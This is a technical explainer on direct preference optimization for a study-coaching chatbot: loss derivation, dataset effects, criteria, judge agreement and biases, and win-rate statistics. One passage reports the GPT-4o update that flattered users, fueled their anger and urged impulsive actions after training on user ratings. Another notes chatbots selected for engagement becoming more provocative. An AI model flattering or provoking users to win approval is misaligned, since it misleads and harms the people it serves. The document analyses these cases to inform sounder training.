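# Direct preference optimization for conversational agents: writing rejected responses from explicit criteria, and what the method can and cannot tune

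## How direct preference optimization learns from pairs of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the behavior of a language model that can already hold a conversation. It uses preference pairs, each containing a conversation so far and two possible next responses, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they considered complex and often unstable.

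The pairs can come from people who read two answers and pick one. They can also come entirely from models, with one model writing the chosen response and a model instructed to fail a particular criterion writing the rejected one. For example, a study-coaching agent's replies might need to stay near 60 words and invite the student to continue. A student says they have read the chapter on photosynthesis twice and remember none of it. A chosen response might suggest closing the book and listing the inputs and outputs from memory, then ask which ones the student can already name. A rejected response might spread the same advice over 200 words, or give it briefly but end with "Good luck" instead of inviting the student to continue.

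Some open training recipes still use DPO in 2026. For example, *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) trained its Japanese models by imitation and then with DPO, using no reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning instead where a program can check an answer or another model can score it, as in mathematics, code and instruction following. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) added it as a stage after DPO.

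### The probability of a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The chat software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end of the turn. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

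```
π(y|x) = π(y1|x) · π(y2|x, y1) · π(y3|x, y1, y2) · …
```

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, y1, y2 and so on are its tokens, and π is the policy, meaning the language model being trained.

Such products are tiny. If each of the roughly 80 tokens in a 60-word reply had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same reply has a log-probability of about −55. This figure is useful mainly for comparing two models on the same reply. If one model gives it −55 and the other −53, the second is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce it.

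### Imitation, and why comparisons came after it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log π(y|x), averaged over the examples. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an example response more probable given the tokens before it. Developers normally leave the user's words out of the loss, so that the coaching model learns to answer students rather than write their complaints.

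Most chat models are trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it would be the obvious method to try first for the coaching agent. However, the SFT loss weights every token of an example equally. An example reply that has 58 words and ends with a question also has a particular opening, a warm tone and frequent semicolons, and nothing marks the length and the question as the features to learn. SFT also doesn't show the model what to avoid. The long replies it used to write become less likely only because all probabilities must sum to one, and the same happens to every other reply that isn't in the data.

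A comparison between two responses supplies some of what is missing. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people's relative judgments are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A tutor who would struggle to write the ideal reply can usually tell which of two replies is better.

Preference pairs can also improve a model after imitation has stopped helping. When Ettinger and colleagues gave their fine-tuned reasoning model more examples to imitate, written by the open model Qwen3 32B, it got worse. They then used responses from Qwen3 32B as the chosen half of preference pairs and responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model, as the rejected half. DPO on those pairs raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 75.8 to 81.9 on a coding benchmark and from 73.5 to 76.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, though its score for following precise instructions fell from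 83.9 to 80.6. Reasoning benchmarks are quite different from the manners of a study coach, but the mechanism is general, and responses that are no longer useful to imitate can still be useful as the chosen half of a pair.

### From a preference to a loss

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. DPO takes over the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Every reply has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

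```
P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The subscripts stand for winning and losing, so y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. The assumption that each response has a single score is restrictive because it rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also fits scripted data awkwardly, because when a developer instructs a model to write the worse response, the chosen response wins by construction and nobody compares the two.

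RLHF uses the assumption in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons. Then they use reinforcement learning to push the policy toward replies with high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, usually the product of SFT. A setting called beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty.

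The step that made DPO possible is algebraic. The best policy for that penalized objective has a known formula:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

π_ref is the reference model, π* is the best policy, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible replies, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible replies. But one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the policy:

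```
r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same conversation. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), so that term cancels, and what remains is computable from the policy and the reference model alone. The separate reward model is no longer necessary. Training the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

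```
margin = β · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) )
             − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

loss   = −log σ( margin ),  averaged over all pairs
```

π_θ is the policy with its current weights θ. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The margin is how much more the policy has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, scaled by beta.

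The gradient shows what happens to the weights. For a single pair it is

```
∇ loss = −β · σ( −margin ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

where ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights so that reply y becomes more probable. Training steps against the gradient, so the expression in square brackets pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−margin) sets how hard. It is 0.5 at the start, comes close to 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, and shrinks toward 0 as the margin grows. Pairs that the policy already separates well thus drop out of the training by degrees.

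### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the 60-word chosen response a log-probability of −55 and the 200-word rejected response −140. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms in the margin are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training the policy gives the chosen response −53 and the rejected one −145. The chosen log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 5. With beta at 0.1,

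```
margin = 0.1 · [ 2 − (−5) ] = 0.7
loss   = −log σ(0.7) = 0.403
```

and the weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. It made no difference that the longer response had a much lower log-probability to begin with, because the loss contains only changes from the reference model. For the same reason the loss does not require that the chosen response gain anything: a fall of 1 against a fall of 8 would also give a margin of 0.7.

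With the same changes and a beta of 0.5, the margin becomes 3.5, and the loss and the weight on the pair are both 0.03, so this pair has almost nothing more to contribute. To reach the same margin at beta 0.1, the policy would need a gap of 35 between the two changes instead of 7. In this sense, a smaller beta allows more change. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published uses 0.1 by default, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put common practice between 0.03 and 0.1, but LLM-jp-4 used 0.5.

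### What a whole dataset teaches

A single pair shows the direction of the push. For someone who builds datasets the more useful question is where thousands of pairs lead together, and Pan and colleagues have a compact answer. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses in the data and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)
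```

where ∝ means "proportional to". The result holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry assumption does. A kind of reply gains if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, it loses in the opposite case, and a smaller beta magnifies both effects.

Sort the coaching agent's replies into three types, with the shares in the table.

| Reply type | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 |
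|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with a question | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Long, with a question | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Short and flat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At beta 1 the exponent is 1, so multiplying each reference share by its ratio gives 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.18, gives the trained shares. At beta 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the ratios become 6.25, 0.44 and 0.25 before the multiplication, and short replies with a question make up 87% of the total. At beta 0.1 the exponent is 10, and all other replies together make up about three in a million. No real run gets that far, because the formula describes the minimum of the loss, with unlimited data and a model that can set every probability freely, while developers usually stop after one or two passes through the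 pairs.

Suppose the developer wanted only engagement from this dataset. At beta 1, replies with a question rise from 80% to 92%, as intended, but short replies also rise from 50% to 72%, which the developer didn't ask for. Long replies with a question fall from 50% to 28% even though they meet the engagement criterion, because they make up 60% of the rejected responses and only 40% of the chosen ones. The loss has no term for engagement, so DPO learns whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the developer's criteria mention it. If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, differences in their usual openings, punctuation and praise would affect the ratio in the same way as the closing question.

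The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are drawn independently, so any chosen type can be paired with any rejected type. In the table's dataset, a short reply with a question is chosen over a long one with a question in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The short reply is therefore chosen in 79% of the pairs that compare these two types, and the DPO loss is smallest when the margin matches those odds.

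Edited pairs violate the assumption because a model writes the rejected response by rewriting the chosen one, so the two are not independent. If the rewrite always adds length, the shorter response is preferred in every pair, and no finite margin minimizes the loss. The formula is then still a fair guide to which way the policy will move, but it does not predict the final shares. Editing also has an advantage, since whatever the rewrite leaves unchanged appears in both responses and largely cancels in the gradient.

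The mathematics also treats each reply's probability as separately adjustable. Pan and colleagues prove on that basis that a good reply that never appears in the pairs receives no training signal. In a neural network, however, the same weights produce every reply, so thousands of pairs about photosynthesis and essay deadlines can change how the agent answers a student of Latin, as well as replies the developer never thought about.

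### On-policy and off-policy responses

An on-policy response is sampled from the model being trained. An off-policy response comes from another model, a person or an older dataset. Both kinds are in current use. For LLM-jp-4, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sampled four replies to each prompt from their own SFT model and had a judge (a language model that scores responses against written criteria) rate them. They used the best reply as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In the Olmo 3 pairs from the two Qwen models, both the chosen and rejected responses are off-policy.

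The effect of DPO depends on where the rejected responses come from. Pan and colleagues examine the case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled afresh from the policy at every step. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y|x) averages to exactly zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one. When beta is small, the weight on each pair stays near one half, so the terms that lower the probability of rejected responses nearly cancel, leaving only the terms that raise the probability of chosen ones. DPO then acts like SFT with a mild pull toward the reference model.

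Their experiment agrees with the algebra. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. But the cancellation depends on the rejected responses being ordinary samples. In LLM-jp-4 they are the worst of four samples, so they are more likely to show the model's failures and they retain some information about what to avoid. That model's developers also drew the samples only once, before training, so the data gradually became less on-policy as training changed the weights.

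A modest share of on-policy responses seems to help. When Pan and colleagues mixed rejected responses from the model itself into an off-policy dataset, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7, which fits their wider finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

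A scripted rejected response, one that a model writes under instructions to fail a criterion, is off-policy even when the policy itself writes it, because the instruction changes the distribution. Told to be curt, the coaching model will produce curt replies that it would hardly ever give a student without that instruction. This matters because the density formula multiplies the reference model's share of each type of reply, so a share that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. If the untrained agent is curt in one reply out of a thousand, then by that formula a dataset full of curt rejected responses can reduce curt replies by at most one in a thousand.

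## Defining the qualities to tune and how to measure them

In DPO, the model learns what a developer means by "engaging" or "concise" only from the pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and the developer later uses the same definitions to judge whether the training worked. If two judges interpret "engaging" differently, some pairs will counteract others, and the test scores won't reliably show whether the model improved.

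Model judges agree less with human experts when a criterion is worded vaguely. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they matched the experts on 78–84% of items for the criterion "Addresses Requirements", but on only 50–66% for the vaguer "Clear Execution".

### Two criteria for the study coach

A judge can apply a criterion more reliably if the criterion names specific features of the text. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide to DPO for developers, grades the tone of a customer-support agent from 0 to 4. A reply needs at least one emoji, exclamation or upbeat phrase to score 3, and a polite reply without any of these scores 2.

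The study coach's criteria could read as follows.

> A reply shows engagement if it refers to something specific the student said and ends with a question or small task about the student's own work that needs more than "yes", "no" or "thanks" in response.

> Conciseness: the reply has 45 to 75 words, and every sentence adds advice, a reason or a question that no other sentence supplies.

For engagement, the judge must quote the words that satisfy each half. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) used this rule to raise the agreement between two judges of counseling replies from 0.33 to 0.60 on the kappa scale explained below. For conciseness, a program counts the words, and the judge quotes any sentence that repeats another.

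Take again the student who has read the chapter on photosynthesis twice and remembers none of it. This reply passes on both criteria, with exactly 60 words:

> Reading twice and remembering nothing is common, because rereading makes a page familiar without making you recall it. You could close the book and write down what photosynthesis takes in and gives out, even if you have to guess, then check your list against the chapter and mark the gaps. Which of the inputs can you already name without looking?

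Small changes produce the failing and borderline replies.

| Criterion | Change to the reply | Words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | None | 60 | Pass |
| Engagement | Last sentence becomes "Repeat this tomorrow and the chapter will stick. Good luck!" | 60 | Fail |
| Engagement | Last sentence becomes "Does that sound like something you could try this evening?" | 60 | Borderline, counts as a fail |
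| Conciseness | None | 60 | Pass |
| Conciseness | New opening: "I'm so sorry to hear that you have read the chapter on photosynthesis twice and still remember none of it. That must be really frustrating, and many students feel exactly the same way." | 93 | Fail |
| Conciseness | Before the question: "In other words, test yourself instead of reading the chapter a third time." | 73 | Borderline, counts as a fail |

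Without a ruling and an example, judges would disagree about the borderline replies. A judge given only the word "engaging" might well pass "Does that sound like something you could try this evening?" because it is a question. But the student can answer "yes" and leave, and the sentence would fit a reply on any subject. The 73-word reply is within the limit, and some people would accept the repeated advice as emphasis. The developer could reasonably rule the other way on either reply, as long as the ruling and the example appear next to the criterion, where every judge will see them.

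Both criteria also need exceptions. A student who writes "thanks, that's all for tonight" shouldn't get another question, and 75 words may be too few for one who asks for a full explanation of how plants make sugar. Judges can mark such cases "does not apply", so they count neither for nor against the model.

Neither criterion mentions photosynthesis, so both work for every conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies 102 such criteria to every conversation between a health agent and a simulated patient. It reports that only 14% of the criteria in HealthBench, an earlier benchmark of health conversations, can be reused across conversations.

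### Three meanings of engagement

The engagement criterion above concerns features of a single reply, such as a closing question or a callback to the student's own words. A judge can check these from the text alone. People who run chatbots often use "engagement" to mean the length of a conversation or how often users come back. Conversation length is known only when the conversation ends, and repeat use takes weeks to observe.

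The three don't always rise and fall together. A student who gets a good answer may close the app after two messages, while a confused or irritated one may write ten. Each side of a preference pair also contains only the next response, so training on conversation length requires working out which replies kept people talking.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They had 3.1 million chatbot messages and as many from users. They tested several signals for labeling a chatbot message as good, such as whether the user replied at all, replied with at least 20 words, or replied joyfully with at least five. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that message. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and the classifier picked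 one. This method, called sample-and-rerank, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, unlike DPO or reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared the picked replies with the ordinary chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled unwanted features.

| Signal | Crowdworkers preferred new / ordinary reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
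| User replies at all | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| User replies with 20 words or more | 43% / 31% | 17% | 12.5% | 15% |
| User replies joyfully, with 5 words or more | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Selecting for any user reply made the chatbot no better and more often controversial, possibly because provoked users write back, as Pang and colleagues suggest. People liked the version selected for long replies best, though it was also more often unfriendly. Each percentage comes from 200 comparisons or replies, except that crowdworkers made only 100 comparisons for the signal "user replies at all". With samples this small, chance could just about explain the rise from 17% to 24.5%, but it is a less likely explanation for the fall to 8.5%.

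Most of the signals also led to more replies that asked for information, up from 32.5% to as much as 60%. Some of this increase did not come from the user signals, because picking the most probable of the 20 candidates raised the figure to 43%. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send. This is evidently hard to predict from one reply, since their best classifier was right 58.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, so they dropped that signal.

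User approval can also be a misleading signal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its updates with reinforcement learning and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

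OpenAI's tests before the release looked good too, including a trial in which it tracked a small number of users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and went ahead because the trial users liked the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company made this diagnosis early and did not support it with an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

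Although neither case involved DPO, the same signals could cause similar problems if they are used to build preference pairs. If the chosen responses are those that students answered or liked, and provocation or flattery is more common in them than in the rejected responses, DPO will make it more common in the policy's responses too. A criterion about the reply itself is safer to train on, though it is still a stand-in for what the developer wants. Conversation length and return visits are worth recording after release, preferably alongside a measure of what students have learned.

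### Ranking responses with automatic metrics

A developer with no users yet can use programs to rank replies. In *PersoDPO*, Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) wanted replies that fit both the conversation and a short description of the user, called the persona. They had six models, three open and three commercial, write short JSON replies to 1,500 conversations.

They scored each reply by averaging four automatic metrics, two for consistency with the persona and two mainly for coherence with the conversation, then adding a bonus for keeping to the required length and format. Length counted twice as much as format, because strict enforcement of the format had made the replies worse. They formed about 9,000 pairs from replies whose total scores clearly differed, with the higher-scoring reply as the chosen one. They then trained a small Qwen2 model with a variant of DPO that gives more weight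 to pairs with a wider gap in score.

For comparison, they trained the same model with plain DPO on pairs of replies, one correctly formatted and one incorrectly formatted. They tested both versions on 1,000 new conversations.

| Metric | Plain DPO | PersoDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency (C) | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Closeness to the persona (P) | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Coherence by entailment (UE) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
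| Coherence by a trained evaluator (Coh-UniEval) | 0.98 | 0.70 |

PersoDPO scored higher on three metrics. Afzoon and colleagues describe its Coh-UniEval score as slightly lower, but that gap is the largest in the table. They used the same four metrics to rank the training replies and to evaluate the result, so the gains show that training can raise these metrics. No human readers checked whether the replies had improved. The comparison also leaves out the model before tuning, so it is hard to tell how much either version gained.

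The study coach can use the same length check, which takes almost no effort to run. Adding the scores for all criteria into one total is riskier, because a very engaging 200-word reply could then outrank a good 60-word one. Separate scores for each criterion show when an engaging reply is too long.

### Agreement between judges

The percentage of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading when most replies pass. Suppose each judge passes 90 of 100 coaching replies for engagement. They both pass the same 83 and both fail the same 3, so they agree on 86%. But two judges who passed 90% of replies at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

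```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
  = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22
```

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judges agreed (0.86), and p_e is the share on which random judges would agree (0.82). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly called substantial agreement. The two judges in the example score far below that range, mainly because they rarely fail the same reply, and failures are what the coach's developer most needs to find.

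In Pang and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the experts could choose either reply or a tie, and they gave the same verdict on 64.5% of 200 comparisons (kappa 0.46). The crowdworkers' majority vote matched the experts on 86%. On narrow questions, such as whether a reply asks for information, the same model matched the experts more than 90% of the time. The narrow questions had fewer possible answers, which makes agreement easier, but the gap still favors specific criteria over a general question about which reply is better.

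Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and found that they agreed with people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, but with a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Anyone who reports both numbers should compute them on the same items.

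People disagree with each other too, which limits how closely a model judge can be expected to agree with them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each checked 30 replies for rule violations. The kappa between the model judge and the annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators. Agreement also depends on which human reference is used. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

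An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of three models judged replies to users with signs of psychosis. Its overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, but the kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

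For the coach, two people could label about 100 replies on each criterion, without seeing each other's verdicts or the model judge's. The set should contain plenty of failures, because kappa is unstable when there are few. Where the two people disagree, the criterion's wording probably needs work. After revising it, they should label a fresh set, because a criterion adjusted to fit the first 100 replies will look more reliable on those replies than it is. Last, they should compare the model judge's verdicts with their own, calculating a separate kappa for each criterion.

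### Known biases of model judges

Model judges can agree with people on average and still favor one reply for a bad reason. The best-known bias comes from the order in which the replies appear. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024.

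Other judges are still sensitive to the order of the replies. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time they repeated a test, yet it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time, so its consistency was not evidence of good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. All eight were sensitive to order, one of them in 24 of 100 cases. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a verdict that changes as a tie.

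The evidence on length is more mixed. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, the five 2026 judges were less likely to choose it, even though they had been instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favored longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but a judge that rewards useful length and penalizes padding could also produce that result.

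Training the coach for conciseness will make its replies shorter, and a judge that penalizes padding may then also pick them as more engaging. One check is to compute the engagement result separately for comparisons between replies of similar length.

Warmth can also mislead a judge. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, both kinds of judge often changed their verdicts, and a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain all of the drop.

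The third bias is toward a judge's own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by less than a tenth of a position. The bias persisted with and without written criteria.

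Specific criteria don't stop model judges from favoring their own replies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with criteria that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. When a reply failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the reply was their own. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two replies than when they checked criteria one reply at a time. In medical conversations, criteria about communication were among the most susceptible to the bias.

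In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference bias, and sometimes showed more. Asking about one dimension at a time instead of overall quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families also reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

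Self-preference, a judge model's bias toward text like its own, is a particular risk when DPO uses model-written pairs. Training moves the policy toward the style of the model that wrote the chosen responses. If that model is also the judge, it may rate the tuned coach higher because of this resemblance, even if the coach invites students to continue no more often than before. The judge should therefore come from a different family than the policy and the models that write the pairs. For example, if the coach is a Qwen model and Claude writes the pairs, a Gemini or GPT model could judge.

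### Measuring the untrained model first

The developer should set aside test conversations before building any pairs, and run the untrained model on them. The result is a failure profile, which records how often the model commits each kind of failure. Suppose that of 200 replies, 124 exceed 75 words, 38 end without any invitation, 30 end with something like "Does that make sense?", and none has fewer than 45 words. This agent mostly needs shorter replies and better closing questions. Rejected responses that fail by being curt would be largely wasted, since there is almost nothing to reduce. (Zero in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.)

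The sampling settings should match those of the finished product, because a model that always picks its most probable token may show fewer kinds of failure than one that samples. Noting which failures occur together also helps. If most of the long replies also lack a question, the model may be explaining everything and leaving the student nothing to do.

A single average score does not show which faults produced it. In its developer guide, OpenAI scored the untrained support agent at 2.525 out of 4 for tone. A model that always writes pleasant, slightly flat replies could get that score, and so could one that is sometimes exuberant and sometimes cold, but the two would need different rejected responses.

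The next comparison is a prompt-only baseline, which needs no training. The developer adds the two criteria, perhaps with the passing example, to the instructions that the untrained model receives before each conversation. If the model then writes 60-word replies with good questions, DPO may add little beyond making the longer prompt unnecessary. If it doesn't, the replies that still fail the criteria are good candidates for the preference pairs.

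For a fair comparison, the developer should put some effort into wording the prompt, using conversations outside the test set. The developer should then compare the tuned model with both the plain untrained model and the prompted one. If the tuned model beats only the plain one, a paragraph of instructions might have worked as well. Testing a fourth version, the tuned model with the criteria in its prompt, shows whether combining the two methods works better than either alone.

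### Reading a win rate

The win rate is the share of test conversations in which the judge prefers the tuned model's reply to the baseline's. If ties count as half a win, a result of 0.5 means parity. Suppose the tuned coach wins 58 of 100 comparisons on engagement, with no ties. Another 100 conversations would give a somewhat different number, and a 95% interval shows how much uncertainty the sample leaves. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

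```
centre     = ( p + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
half-width = z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

p = 0.58, n = 100, z = 1.96:
0.577 ± 0.095  =  0.48 to 0.67
```

where p is the observed win rate, n the number of comparisons and z the constant for 95%. The interval includes 0.5, so the result doesn't exclude parity. The coach may be clearly better, or no better at all. With 116 wins in 200, the same 58%, the interval would be 0.51 to 0.65 and would just exclude it.

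It is better to choose the number of conversations in advance, because a developer who stops as soon as the whole interval is above 0.5 will declare success too often. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 65%. The same calculation gives about 400 for a true rate of 58%. A developer who tries ten versions of the model and reports the best will also declare success too often.

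The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten replies from one conversation share a student and a topic, so 100 replies from ten conversations contain less information than 100 replies from 100 conversations. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the judge prefers the tuned coach because its replies are shorter, using 4,000 conversations will narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

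## Generating the chosen responses

After settling the criteria and the failure profile, the developer needs a good reply for every training conversation. A stronger model could write the study coach's chosen responses with the two criteria in its prompt, or the coach could write them itself from the same prompt. A model could also rewrite an existing reply, such as one of the coach's own 120-word answers, until it meets both criteria. These sources differ in cost and in what the policy learns from them besides engagement and conciseness.

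### A stronger model with the criteria in its prompt

Short replies cost little to generate. Two thousand replies of 60 words come to about 160,000 tokens, which would cost $4 at $25 per million tokens. The prompts, any hidden reasoning and the discarded replies add to that, but people would charge far more for the same work. Some providers forbid customers from using model replies to train competing models, so the developer should read the terms first.

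The larger cost is that the policy learns everything else that sets the stronger model apart. The density formula shows this most clearly when the rejected responses are the policy's ordinary replies. The rejected distribution π_l is then the same as π_ref, and the formula becomes

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(1/β)

β = 1:   π_DPO(y|x) = π_w(y|x)
```

Pan and colleagues point out that at a beta of 1, the best policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. It would have the stronger model's vocabulary, usual openings and mistakes as well as its closing questions. A smaller beta exaggerates all these differences, although real training stops well short of the formula's minimum.

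*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to give small open models a persistent character. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas, including sarcastic, nonchalant and loving ones.

1. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes a willingness to tease gently and to joke about its own imperfections.
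2. They combined LIMA, an existing set of general prompts, with new prompts relevant to the constitution. They wrote several by hand for each statement and had Llama 3.3 70B produce more in the same vein. The new prompts greatly reduced the amount of data they needed.
3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts with the constitution in its instructions. Its answers became the chosen responses.
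4. The student, meaning the model they were training, answered the same prompts without the constitution. Its answers became the rejected responses.
5. They ran DPO with a beta of 0.1 and two extra terms in the loss.
6. The student then wrote 12,000 transcripts in its new character, and they fine-tuned it on these with SFT. In 10,000 of them it answered questions about itself, for example by writing its own encyclopedia entry, and in 2,000 it held a ten-turn conversation with itself.

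The loss in step 5 has the form

```
loss = DPO loss  +  0.1 · [ −log π_θ(y_w|x) ]  +  divergence penalty
```

The middle term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. It falls only if that response becomes more probable, whereas the DPO loss can fall even if it doesn't. Maiya and colleagues added the divergence penalty for stability. It grows as the policy's probabilities for each token move away from their starting values.

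To test robustness, the researchers told the trained models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier correctly identified the persona from the reply more often, on average, for the trained models than for models given only a persona prompt or steered by altering their internal activations. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

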